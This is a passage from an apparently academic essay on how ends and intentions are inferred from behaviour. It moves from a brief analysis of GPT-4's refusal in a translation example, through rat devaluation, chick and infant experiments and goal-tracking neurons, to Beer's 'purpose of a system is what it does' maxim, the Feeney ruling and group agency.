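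Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the added sentence stated it. In that case, it did not intend to give the user dangerous knowledge, just as the nephew did not intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, Ward and colleagues say, it may have intended to instruct the user.

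But even on the second interpretation, the refusal is poor evidence of that intention. GPT-4 refused because its priorities had changed, not because the user's knowledge was now guaranteed. An observer could check this by naming the subject of the instructions without saying that the user already knew about it. If GPT-4 still refused, mentioning the subject would be enough to explain the refusal. To choose between the two interpretations, the observer could show GPT-4 the French text in a separate conversation and ask what it was for. A correct answer would make it less likely that GPT-4 had failed to recognise the instructions. It might still have overlooked their purpose while translating, even if it could recognise them when asked.

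## Experiments on how animals pursue ends and how people recognise them

A rat that presses a lever and gets a food pellet may be pressing to get the food, or it may press only because pressing was rewarded in that cage before, without expecting any particular result. An experimenter can't tell the rat that things have changed, as someone could tell the man at the pump that the house is empty, so psychologists have looked for other ways to change what an animal's action brings about or how much the animal wants the result.

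### Making the food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, left the effect of pressing alone and changed its value to the rat. They ran two experiments, each with the same three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type of food that came whether they pressed or not.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food they had pressed for, by pairing it with illness. They gave a control group an aversion to the free food.
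3. Both groups went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control rats. A general loss of appetite can't explain this, because the control rats had learned to dislike a different food. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The last stage is run without food because a rat that gets food during the test can learn from it. The rat might press out of habit, taste something disgusting, and press less from then on. When the lever delivers nothing, to press less the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports that rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one when the test had no pellets,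 but pressed less when the levers delivered pellets again. A test with food would have wrongly suggested that they had been pressing for the pellets all along.

The 1981 result is good evidence that the food mattered to the rats when they pressed the lever. It doesn't settle how narrowly to describe their end, since a rat that has come to dislike the pellets may originally have wanted their taste or just a safe meal.

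### When practice makes the food irrelevant

Long training can remove the effect. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they had an aversion to them, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing despite the aversion. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever and the cage comes to trigger the pressing directly. If so, the same animal might press the lever to get food early in training and out of habit later, using the same movement.

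Whether a habitual rat is pursuing an end depends on what one means by an end. On Wright's account, even this rat presses in order to get food. Devaluation tests only whether the animal's current desire for the food still controls its behaviour. A rat can fail that test even though any explanation of its pressing would have to mention food.

Long training doesn't always have this result. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after the experimenters let them drink some. This may be partly because they had to press three times on average for each reward. Animals seem to form habits more readily when rewards become available after intervals of time.

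People are harder still to turn into creatures of habit in a laboratory. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, with 31 participants, found that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's training cut back. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce an effect of this kind:

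| What people worked for | Participants | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pictures of coins, worth points | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
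| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, 16 blocks | 3 days, 96 blocks |

None of the five experiments showed that more training made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, participants pressed a pedal to protect whichever wrist was about to get a shock. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, participants cut their presses for that wrist by 74% and for the other by only 2%.

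People may need weeks of practice to form a habit, or may be able to override one when they have time to think. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that people described a response as more automatic when they had repeated it more, but the extra repetition did not make them worse at changing it.

Researchers who later repeated the snack experiment noticed that most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they were full of, and suggested that the task creates habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that somebody who is full of crisps may still want to win some for later, or may press because there is nothing else to do. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks, so that one of the two outcomes came to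 mean a loss. Training again made no difference, and far fewer people appeared to act out of habit. Those who did tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and some had misunderstood the instructions.

So an experimenter who wrongly believes that a subject no longer wants something will mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. This mistake may be less likely with rats, since the experimenter can see whether a rat still eats the pellets, and a rat is unlikely to be saving them for later.

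### Breaking the link between act and reward

Instead of spoiling the reward, an experimenter can guarantee it, by delivering food just as often when a rat does nothing as when it presses. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a harsher version, in which pressing made a reward less likely. They measured the link by the difference between two probabilities:

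ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

This was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 during training and 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 during the test. In a 120-second test block, someone who pressed every second would collect about 72 rewards, compared with about 108 for someone who never pressed.

In the first experiment, 50 students practised with one signal for 24 blocks and with another for six. When the link reversed, the students' pressing fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the well-practised signal, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two more experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

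The students kept receiving rewards during this test, so they could have learned by trial and error that pressing had become pointless, without working it out in advance. The result is therefore weaker evidence of acting for an end than the result of a devaluation test in which no food is given, although the students' ratings suggest that, as a group, they noticed the change.

### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

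In 1990 Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes turned these two kinds of test into criteria for intentional action. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), their reply to critics, restates the position. An animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if there is experimental evidence that it rests on a belief that the action brings about a result and a desire for that result. The belief criterion requires the action to respond to changes in whether it causes the result, and the desire criterion requires it to respond to changes in how much the animal wants the result. A rat's lever pressing can meet both criteria after moderate training.

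Heyes and Dickinson argued that walking towards food can fail to be purposeful, even though it looks at least as purposeful as pressing a lever. Their example came from Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), which tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a narrow runway with a familiar food cup. A device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach it only by walking away from it. For the other 20 it moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual.

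Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half the whole visible surroundings moved with it.

| What moved | Trials in which chicks reached a fleeing cup | Trials in which chicks reached a cup that moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| Cup and surroundings | 22% | 94% |

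Some of the chicks chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the device off on the last day, every group reached the food in at least 96% of trials.

Heyes and Dickinson concluded from the failures that chicks' approach to food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get them to it. If it did, a hundred trials ought to have changed the belief, and with it the behaviour. Hershberger interpreted the same data differently, arguing that a chick intends to see the cup looming larger and that its legs bring this about by negative feedback, as a torpedo's steering does. Doubling the cup's movement reverses the feedback, so that each step increases the error. On this reading, the chick has an end throughout but cannot choose its steps.

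One chick's behaviour supports the idea that the chicks were after the food. It stood sideways with its neck stretched, looking over the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape fixed above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it put its head down and ate. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did, but it soon stopped and went back to sidestepping.

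The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that Heyes and Dickinson's criteria were too narrow. They pointed out that the chicks reached the food in roughly 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. They also complained that such tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings, where food does not retreat at twice the speed of an animal walking towards it. Finally, they argued that a state such as a bee's map of its surroundings might be about something even if the behaviour it causes fails to meet the criteria.

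Heyes and Dickinson answered the point about success with data from a pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a small light because it had signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. As the pecking gradually died out, the light came with food again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it thought pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it revived the pecking instead.

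This argument is strong for the pigeon but applies less directly to the chicks. The chicks that faced only a moving cup did show something similar, since each improved and then got worse. Hershberger's explanation is that they learned to walk to the glitter tape, where the cup would meet them, and then began to turn towards the cup too early.

In discussing the bee's map, Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell that a state was about something for the animal, and not just for the scientist, unless it guided behaviour that made sense given its content. Because evolution makes much behaviour look sensible in ordinary conditions, they concluded that experimenters have to create conditions in which the usual behaviour stops working.

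That is reasonable if the question is whether the animal has a belief about what its action does, but it is too strict as a test of whether the animal has an end at all. A person wearing goggles that reverse left and right will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup, but is still reaching for the cup. Heyes and Dickinson themselves say that failing the test may only mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, rats that have learned to work for sugar water while hungry do not adjust their work when they become thirsty instead, unless they have already tried the rewards while thirsty and learned what they are worth in that state.

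### Neurons that track progress towards a goal

The theory that intention is an internal state suggests that an animal represents its end, and recordings from the brain might show whether it does. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice in a maze of nine locations. Water appeared at four of these in a fixed order, and after the fourth the mouse could start again at the first. The experimenters kept changing the four locations. Experienced mice often went straight from the fourth location to the first on their first round of a new task, before they had seen that this would be rewarded, so they had evidently learned that the task was a loop.

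El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain, in seven of the mice. They found that 74% of the recorded neurons responded to the mouse's progress towards its next reward. Some fired early on the way, some in the middle and some just before arrival, whether the trip was long or short and wherever the water was. Speed, elapsed time and distance did not explain the pattern.

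A brain that registers being halfway to a goal must have some information about where the goal is, so to that extent the finding supports the idea that the brain represents the end internally. But a neuron that fires halfway to any reward doesn't indicate which reward the mouse is heading for. Some of the progress neurons in the same study help with this, because they also fired at a fixed point in the task after a particular step, and together they carried information about the steps still to come.

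*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reports that a classifier could identify an animal's current pattern of goals from two-second stretches of brain activity, even while the animal was standing still, so the activity can't be a mere by-product of running in a certain direction. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, a 2025 review, describes monkeys that set their own goals in a task where they could save up a reward over several choices before spending it. Neurons in the amygdala became more active with each choice to save, and their activity rose more steeply when the monkey was going to spend sooner. Nothing outside the monkey marked its progress, so the neurons were apparently tracking a plan.

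These findings make it hard to maintain that ends are never represented in the brain, but they don't yet show what the mouse's end is. The same neurons might fire in the same order whether the mouse wanted the water or was only repeating a routine that used to bring water. Letting the mice drink their fill before a session would help to distinguish these possibilities. If they then stopped running for the water but the signals for the route remained, those signals would correspond to the route rather than to the desire for water.

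### How infants and adults recognise ends

Experiments on how people judge ends study the observer rather than the agent. Infants are good subjects because nobody has taught them a theory of action. They cannot say what they think, but they look longer at events they find new or unexpected.

In Amanda Woodward's *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998), infants watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The actor now reached either to the same side for the other toy or to the other side for the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the other toy, even though the arm moved as before. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. When a rod rather than a hand touched the toy, nine-month-olds did not show this effect.

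The infants treated the toy as more important to the reach than the path was. It is less clear that they thought the actor wanted the toy. She reached for it because the experiment required her to, so an infant who thought she preferred that toy would have been mistaken.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues tested whether infants expect efficient action in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995). One-year-olds watched a film in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with the barrier out of the way, so the jump was unnecessary. Both groups then saw films without the barrier, in which the small circle either made the same jump or went straight across. Infants who had first seen it jump over the barrier looked longer at the jump, which was no longer needed, than at the straight path. The control group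 showed no such preference. The first group apparently expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal rather than repeat its earlier movement.

In 2017 Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke extended this finding in three experiments with a total of 60 six-month-olds, half the age of the original infants. These infants also expected an agent to take the most efficient path available, even when it had previously moved inefficiently, so they cannot just have been predicting that the agent would go on as before.

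To draw such conclusions, an infant must assume that the circle can, so to speak, see the barrier. Bennett (1991) makes the general point in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants "only if we know what it thinks".

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Their model works out how likely an agent would be to take the observed path if it were heading sensibly, with occasional mistakes, for each possible goal. It then applies Bayes' rule:

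P(goal | path, surroundings) ∝ P(path | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

Suppose an agent might be heading for A or B, and the two are equally likely at the start. If each step it takes is twice as probable for an agent heading for A, then after three steps A is eight times as likely as B, so the probability of A is 8/9. If B lies behind a wall with a gap in it and the agent walks past the gap, B becomes less likely, whereas if the wall were solid, the same steps might be the best route to either goal.

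Baker and colleagues showed adults films of an agent moving around a maze with three marked goals, pausing at various points to ask how likely each goal was. A model in which agents can change goals along the way had a correlation of about 0.97 with people's average ratings. The correlation was about 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal, and about the same for a rule that used only the latest move. People therefore seem to consider the whole path while allowing for the agent to change its goal.

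The agent in the maze was an animated figure with no actual goal. The correlation measures how well the model predicts the observers' judgements about ends, and it would have been just as high if those judgements were systematically wrong. The model also assumes that agents choose roughly rationally, an assumption that behaviour alone cannot justify.

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel had shown much earlier that people reason this way even about simple moving shapes. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) they made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living things, mostly people, who chased, fought, hid and escaped.

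Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, and the students may have correctly recognised what the film depicted. But the large triangle was not trying to catch anyone, and even if all 34 students had told the same story, this would not have shown that it had an end. Their agreement shows that they shared assumptions about what chasing looks like. If Adams and Dickinson's rats had pressed as much as ever for food that now disgusted them, observers would have been wrong to think they were pressing to get the food. The triangle can't be tested in this way, because the disc can't be made less worth catching.

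## Whether an institution's purpose is what it does

People attribute ends to hospitals, armies and governments as readily as the students in Heider and Simmel's experiment attributed them to a triangle. Most institutions have an official purpose, but the British management consultant Stafford Beer advised observers not to rely on it. His maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does", is a strong version of the claim that ends can be identified from effects. Taken literally, it removes the distinction between intended and unintended effects.

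### Beer's maxim

Beer worked in management cybernetics, which applies the theory of feedback and control to organisations. He used the maxim in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and repeated it for decades. In his University of Valladolid address, *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he said that it stood for "bald fact", a better starting point than the usual attributions of good intention.

Some of Beer's admirers treat his maxim as a definition. Veryard's *Approach* quotes Bill Livingstone, who heard Beer speak in 1986 and shortened the maxim to POSIWID. Livingstone wrote that what a system does is "by definition, its purpose", and that he had never met a disconfirming example. But if the maxim is true by definition, nothing could disconfirm it, so the lack of counterexamples is no evidence for it.

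Beer's examples suggest a milder view. A car company moved spare parts between its repair shops, perhaps to avoid tying up money in stock. For Beer, who was waiting for his car, this was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He acknowledged that such examples might be absurd, but used them to argue that purpose is something an observer imputes to a system. The same company can then have one purpose for its accountants and another for its customers. This view makes the maxim easier to defend, but less useful to anyone who wants to know what the managers were trying to do.

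Beer did not think that bad results must be deliberate. *The Culpabliss Error* (Beer, 1996) describes a Canadian province whose legislators wanted to protect women who hitch-hiked alone. They passed a law requiring courts to accept a woman's testimony if she accused a driver of rape. Beer says that only an idiot would then risk offering a lift, so the law left women stranded at the roadside. He called the legislators' fault "culpabliss", meaning culpable ignorance of consequences, and did not conclude that they had wanted to strand the women.

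He explained bureaucracies in a similar way. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a record of his talks, he describes departments that exist to support the rest of an organisation but come to work for their own survival. He preferred this explanation to "damn bureaucrats, they're at it again". The explanation still attributes ends to people, since he says officials are securing their futures and pensions, but it doesn't require anyone to want the organisation to fail.

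### The hospital and the buses

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does with several counterexamples. If the maxim were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian military would be to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The first two examples describe how far an institution has achieved its end, not the end itself, and the third describes a side effect.

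A defender can reply that an observer should consider everything the buses do, including carrying passengers. But a longer list of effects doesn't show which of them the city runs the buses to produce.

*Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (Alexander, 2025) responds to the many readers who defended the maxim. One argued that a hospital really is designed to cure 66% of its patients, given its budget, its doctors and the available drugs. Alexander asks what would happen if the hospital were on course to cure 70% next year and someone suggested getting Dr Smith to start drinking again to bring the rate back down to 66%. He argues that the managers would fire whoever suggested it, but would eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. As with the torpedo, their response to a disturbance shows what they are aiming for.

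This rules out 66% as the hospital's end, but it doesn't show that curing patients is its only end. Alexander allows that the managers might hesitate over an expensive or inconvenient improvement. If they could easily afford a better treatment but rejected it because it brought in less revenue, revenue would seem to be one of their ends too.

Beer added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do. Alexander's counterexample is Iran's intelligence service, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that it is trying to keep them out, we can expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli communications. If Beer's principle rules out that assumption, we have no reason to expect espionage rather than some unrelated activity. Predicting the service's behaviour from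 its assumed aim is Dennett's method, and it works here even though the service keeps failing.

### Lasting failure as evidence

The most popular defence of the maxim among Alexander's readers was the weaker claim that if an institution consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, an observer should consider whether it is succeeding at a different one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but objects that the maxim makes it sound like the only possible explanation.

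Reddy (2025), in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the maxim as a useful starting point. Reddy treats goals as mental states of individuals and purposes as properties of systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, and an average of their goals might be something none of them wants. Reddy therefore looks at what the institution reliably produces. The maxim works best, Reddy thinks, when incentives rather than hard limits explain the result. For example, a civil service that rewards caution will be slow, even though its staff may see themselves as driving rapid change. The maxim fits Ukraine's military less well, because the military could do little to break the stalemate by reorganising itself.

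This distinction is useful, but it shows only that a result is avoidable, not that the institution exists to produce it. Reddy compares institutions to a thermostat, which brings a room back to the right temperature. To justify the comparison, one would have to show that a civil service that had become faster would tend to slow down again. Even that might not be enough. A tax code may be so complicated that nobody understands it well enough to simplify it. The complexity then sustains itself, as the gas kept Boorse's hose leaking, but it is not the tax code's purpose.

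Lasting failure also has several other explanations, and each suggests something to check:

- **Limited means.** A hospital may cure too few people because insurers will not pay for more care. An observer can see whether it cures more when it gets more money.
- **Conflicting aims.** Alexander describes groups in San Francisco that build shelters for homeless people, and others that try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does what it claims to do, but their efforts cancel out. An observer who treats them as one system will look for a purpose that nobody has.
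- **Lack of control.** A housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper while planning rules and investors make them much more expensive. The right comparison is with prices as they would have been without the bureau.
- **Ignorance.** If officials do not know what their policy is doing, as in Beer's story, an observer can tell them and see whether they change it.

How strongly a lasting failure supports a hidden purpose depends on how common such failures are without one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden purpose. Suppose also that failures go uncorrected 90% of the time when there is a hidden purpose, and 60% of the time when there is not. Learning that a failure has lasted raises the probability to

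0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54) ≈ 14%

Now suppose the people in charge reject a remedy they know to be cheap and effective, and that they are eight times as likely to do this if they have a hidden purpose as if they don't. The probability that they have one rises to about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a refusal to correct a failure can be much better evidence of a hidden purpose than the failure itself.

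Some readers argued that an agency set up to solve a problem acquires an interest in prolonging it. Alexander answered by asking whether crime would fall if there were no police. Presumably it would rise, but that shows only that the police reduce crime, not that they reduce it as much as they could. A more informative test would be how an agency responds to a reform that would make half its staff unnecessary.

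### Manifest and latent functions

Long before this debate, the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished what an institution does from what anyone intends it to do. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1949), he defined a function as a consequence that helps a social system to adapt or adjust. A function is manifest if the participants intend and recognise it, and latent if they do neither. His best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The participants intend the ceremonies to bring rain. The ceremonies fail to do so, but they serve a latent function by bringing the group's scattered members together and strengthening their shared identity.

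Using Merton's terms, we can accept much of what Reddy says without claiming that the Hopi hold the ceremonies for the sake of group identity. Merton also didn't count every effect as a function. He used the term "dysfunctions" for consequences that make a system less able to adapt, and he allowed for others that make no difference to the system.

His two definitions do not cover foreseen side effects, however. New York's transport officials know that buses emit exhaust fumes but do not run the buses for that purpose, so the fumes are recognised but not intended.

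A latent function also does not by itself explain why a practice exists. Jon Elster, a critic of functional explanation in the social sciences, argued that the benefit must help to sustain the practice through some causal feedback. If groups that gave up their ceremonies drifted apart, while groups that kept them survived and passed them on, group identity would help to explain why the ceremonies persist. Without some such process, the benefit is only a fortunate result.

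### "Because of" or "in spite of"

A single decision often leaves more evidence of its reasons than a long-standing practice does. Alexander gives the example of the US ban on selling advanced chips to China. One could suppose from its effects alone that President Biden wanted to keep the Chinese from playing video games. People reject this explanation because they know what Biden said, who lobbied for the ban and what policymakers were worried about. Courts use similar evidence when deciding why a legislature passed a law.

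In Massachusetts, veterans who qualified for a civil service job had lifetime priority over all other qualified candidates. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score in a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The law moved her down to sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because federal law had limited the number of women in the armed forces.

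*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a law that did not mention sex. Under the US Supreme Court's earlier decisions, the law was therefore unconstitutional only if the legislature had a discriminatory purpose. Feeney argued that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that the legislature must have foreseen the law's effect on women. The Court rejected her argument 7–2. Justice Stewart wrote that a discriminatory purpose requires the legislature to have acted "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,' its adverse effects". This standard is stricter than the one in the English law of murder, where foresight of a virtually certain death can be enough to establish intention.

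Stewart treated effects as evidence of purpose. He wrote that what a legislature is up to "may be plain from the results its actions achieve, or the results they avoid". He also accepted that harm to a group as inevitable as this supports a strong inference that the legislature wanted it. But he thought other evidence defeated that inference. The state's definition of a veteran had long included women who served, and rewarding military service was a familiar and legitimate aim. The law also disadvantaged many men. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, put the number disadvantaged at about 1.9 million men and 3 million women.

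The number of men is good evidence that the law was not simply a disguised way of preferring men to women, because it would have been a very inefficient one. It is weaker evidence that excluding women was no part of the purpose. As Justice Marshall argued in his dissent, a legislature that wants to help one group may also want to hold back another. He noted that the state could have chosen a milder policy, such as adding points to veterans' examination scores. He also noted that until 1971 the priority had not applied to jobs "especially calling for women", which in practice left women in low-grade clerical work. The exemption shows that someone had thought about how the law affected women, but not whether they wanted to soften that effect or to keep the better jobs for men.

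Critics argue that the test misses other kinds of wrong. Charles Lawrence, in *The Id, the Ego, and Equal Protection* (1987), objected that much discrimination comes from attitudes people do not know they have. David Strauss, in *Discriminatory Intent and the Taming of Brown* (1989), discussed testing instead whether the government would have made the same decision if the harm had fallen on the other group. Suppose nearly all veterans had been women. If the Massachusetts legislature would not then have given them lifetime priority over men, it cared less about harm to women than about harm to men.

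If half of all veterans had been women, the legislators might have passed the law just as willingly, which suggests that they did not pass it to exclude women. But they could still have been indifferent to a harm they would never have imposed on men, and blocking the effect would not reveal that indifference. The Court in *Feeney* therefore reasonably asked what the legislature was aiming at, but a legislature can also treat people unequally without aiming to harm them.

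### Whose intention it is

The Court wrote as if the legislature had one purpose, but its members may have had different ones. Suppose a legislature has three members, and all of them vote for the priority rule. One wants to reward soldiers, another wants veterans' votes, and the third wants to keep women out of senior jobs. The rule passes, but no purpose has majority support. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle concluded in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and that the idea of legislative intent makes no sense.

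The same difficulty affects a test that one of Alexander's readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, took from the doctrine of double effect. She asked whether a system would switch to doing the good without the bad if it could. A cancer hospital would cure more of its patients if it could. But Alexander imagines a charity that helps the poor and pays its chief executive a high salary. The board, the donors and the junior staff would support helping the poor just as much without the salary, but the chief executive would not, so it is not obvious whose answer should count as the charity's.

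Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) offers a way to answer. They argue that a group is itself an agent if it is organised so that it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. The group's views cannot always be those of the majority on each question. Suppose the charity's three trustees agree to cut the salary if and only if it is unusually high and a cut would not drive the chief executive away:

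| | Is the salary unusually high? | Would the chief executive stay after a cut? | Should we cut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are not. To act consistently, the board can vote on the first two questions and accept what follows from them. It will then cut the salary, although two of the three trustees oppose the cut. List and Pettit conclude that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, even though the group's views depend entirely on what its members think and do.

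If they are right, Reddy is wrong to say that only individuals have goals, but it does not follow that everything people call a system has goals. A board that keeps its decisions consistent over time may be an agent, but San Francisco's rival homelessness groups do not together form one, because they have no common procedure for forming aims or acting on them.

The charity's ends then depend on what its own procedures would produce. If the board has the power to cut the salary and would do so once it knew the poor would lose nothing, the high salary is one of the chief executive's ends but not one of the charity's. If the salary is just the latest result of bargaining between factions, and next year's bargain could just as easily reverse it, there may be no fact about whether the charity's purpose is to help the poor or to pay its chief executive well.
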